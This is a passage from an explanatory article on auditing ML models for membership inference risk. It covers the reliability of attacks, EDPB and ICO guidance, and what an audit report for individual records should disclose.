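One review checked 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Where the papers gave enough information, 10 of 37 target models weren't overfitted and 12 of 50 were competitive. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61 combinations, and eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. No attack was both reliable and light on computation against a competitive target model that wasn't overfitted.

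The criticism of the target models is fair, and the cost condition is a real obstacle for many outsiders, but the first condition is too strict. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if the data is only a sample of the population, the target can plausibly deny being in it, because someone else may share the details the attacker knows, and that if the data covers everyone, membership is already known. But in the immunotherapy example, membership reveals a cancer diagnosis even if the data covers only a small fraction of cancer patients. Few people share a long series of exact test results, which makes denial less plausible. Jebreel and colleagues themselves list revealing membership of a sensitive group, such as an addiction treatment programme, as a possible harm.

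The reliability condition can also give a different result for one person than for the pooled records. Aerni and colleagues report a pooled TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10. If 10% of candidates were members, 82% of "member" verdicts would be correct at those rates, so the attack would fail the test. With the most exposed image's TPR of 99.9%, 99% would be correct.

An auditor may also assume a strong attacker on purpose, because attacks may improve and the data holder usually can't recall a model once others have copied it. An attacker needs only enough models to run an attack once, while the auditor's 200 models also serve to measure how often it works. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, which is aimed at developers who audit their own models, defends testing against the strongest known attack because this makes audits reproducible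 and easier to interpret.

An ordinary outsider may not be able to do what a strong attacker can, so a sensible auditor would also run an attack with the data and budget an outsider could plausibly have. If both attacks succeed against someone, the data holder has a good case for accepting some loss of accuracy to protect them. If only the strong attack succeeds, the decision should depend mainly on how damaging it would be to reveal that the person was in the data, and on who might have inside knowledge.

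Instead of DP, Jebreel and colleagues recommend preventing overfitting and, where the data makes disclosure possible, replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. They note that even a 1% loss of performance can be serious in healthcare, particularly for rare diseases. But replacing values changes the dataset, so given the onion effect, an auditor would want to check whose records became newly exposed.

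### What regulators say

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies only to personal data, so developers have an interest in showing that a model is anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) addresses when a model counts as anonymous. According to EDPB slides from 2025 summarising the opinion, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used to create the model, either directly or through queries. The slides list resistance to membership inference among the things to test, alongside resistance to attacks that reconstruct training data or make the model regurgitate it. They also list the model's design, audits and documentation, so a low attack score is only part of the evidence.

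According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the developer has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by itself or another person. Cost therefore matters, as Jebreel and colleagues say, but the developer can't consider only casual outsiders.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) that anyone who trains models and provides them to others should assess whether attacks could reveal personal data from the models, and should keep up with new attacks and defences. It treats membership inference as more serious when the data comes from a sensitive group, such as patients with dementia or HIV. It also warns that models can be vulnerable even if they are not overfitted.

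The ICO's *Information security and integrity*, a set of audit criteria, calls for measures against membership inference and for regular security testing. If the tests find problems, developers should record them in an action plan and a risk register. The criteria don't name a particular attack or set a maximum AUC. The suggested measures include limiting how many queries a user can make and considering whether users need to see confidence scores. A query limit would do little against an attack that needs only one query. Hiding the confidence scores would weaken many attacks, but an attacker could still check whether the model gets the target record's label right.

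### What an audit report should disclose

Jebreel and colleagues complain that papers often leave out basic facts, and ask for loss curves, the gap between training and test performance, the number of members found, running costs, and the variation between repeated runs. A report on individual records should include these and the following:

- The version of the dataset, whether one unit is a record or a person, and how the auditor chose the targets. If a screening score chose them, the report should estimate how many vulnerable records it missed.
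- Whether the figures describe fixed-dataset or average-dataset risk, how the auditor built the OUT training sets, and what share of the available records each model used.
- The training recipe, and how closely the audit models match the released model's losses on training and test data.
- What the attacker knows and sees, how many shadow models they have, and where they get their threshold.
- Every attack the auditor tried, including those that failed, and how the auditor chose the one reported.
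- The number of IN and OUT models per record, the AUC with its margin of error, and the counts of correct and false "member" verdicts at a stated threshold.
- Whether the scores come from models that played no part in selecting the records, and how the auditor corrected for testing many records.
- The share of "member" verdicts that would be correct at one or two realistic rates of membership.
- Any DP guarantee, with ε, δ, the unit it protects, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by removal or replacement.
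- Which changes to the data or training will trigger a new audit.

The public version should give the spread of scores across records and leave out individual results. In the confidential version, Alice's entry might read: "We kept all other records fixed and tested an attacker who had this patient's full record, the model's confidence score and the other training records. The attacker achieved an AUC of 0.95 (95% interval 0.93 to 0.97) on 100 IN and 100 OUT models that we had not used to select this patient. The result applies to the March dataset and the current training code."
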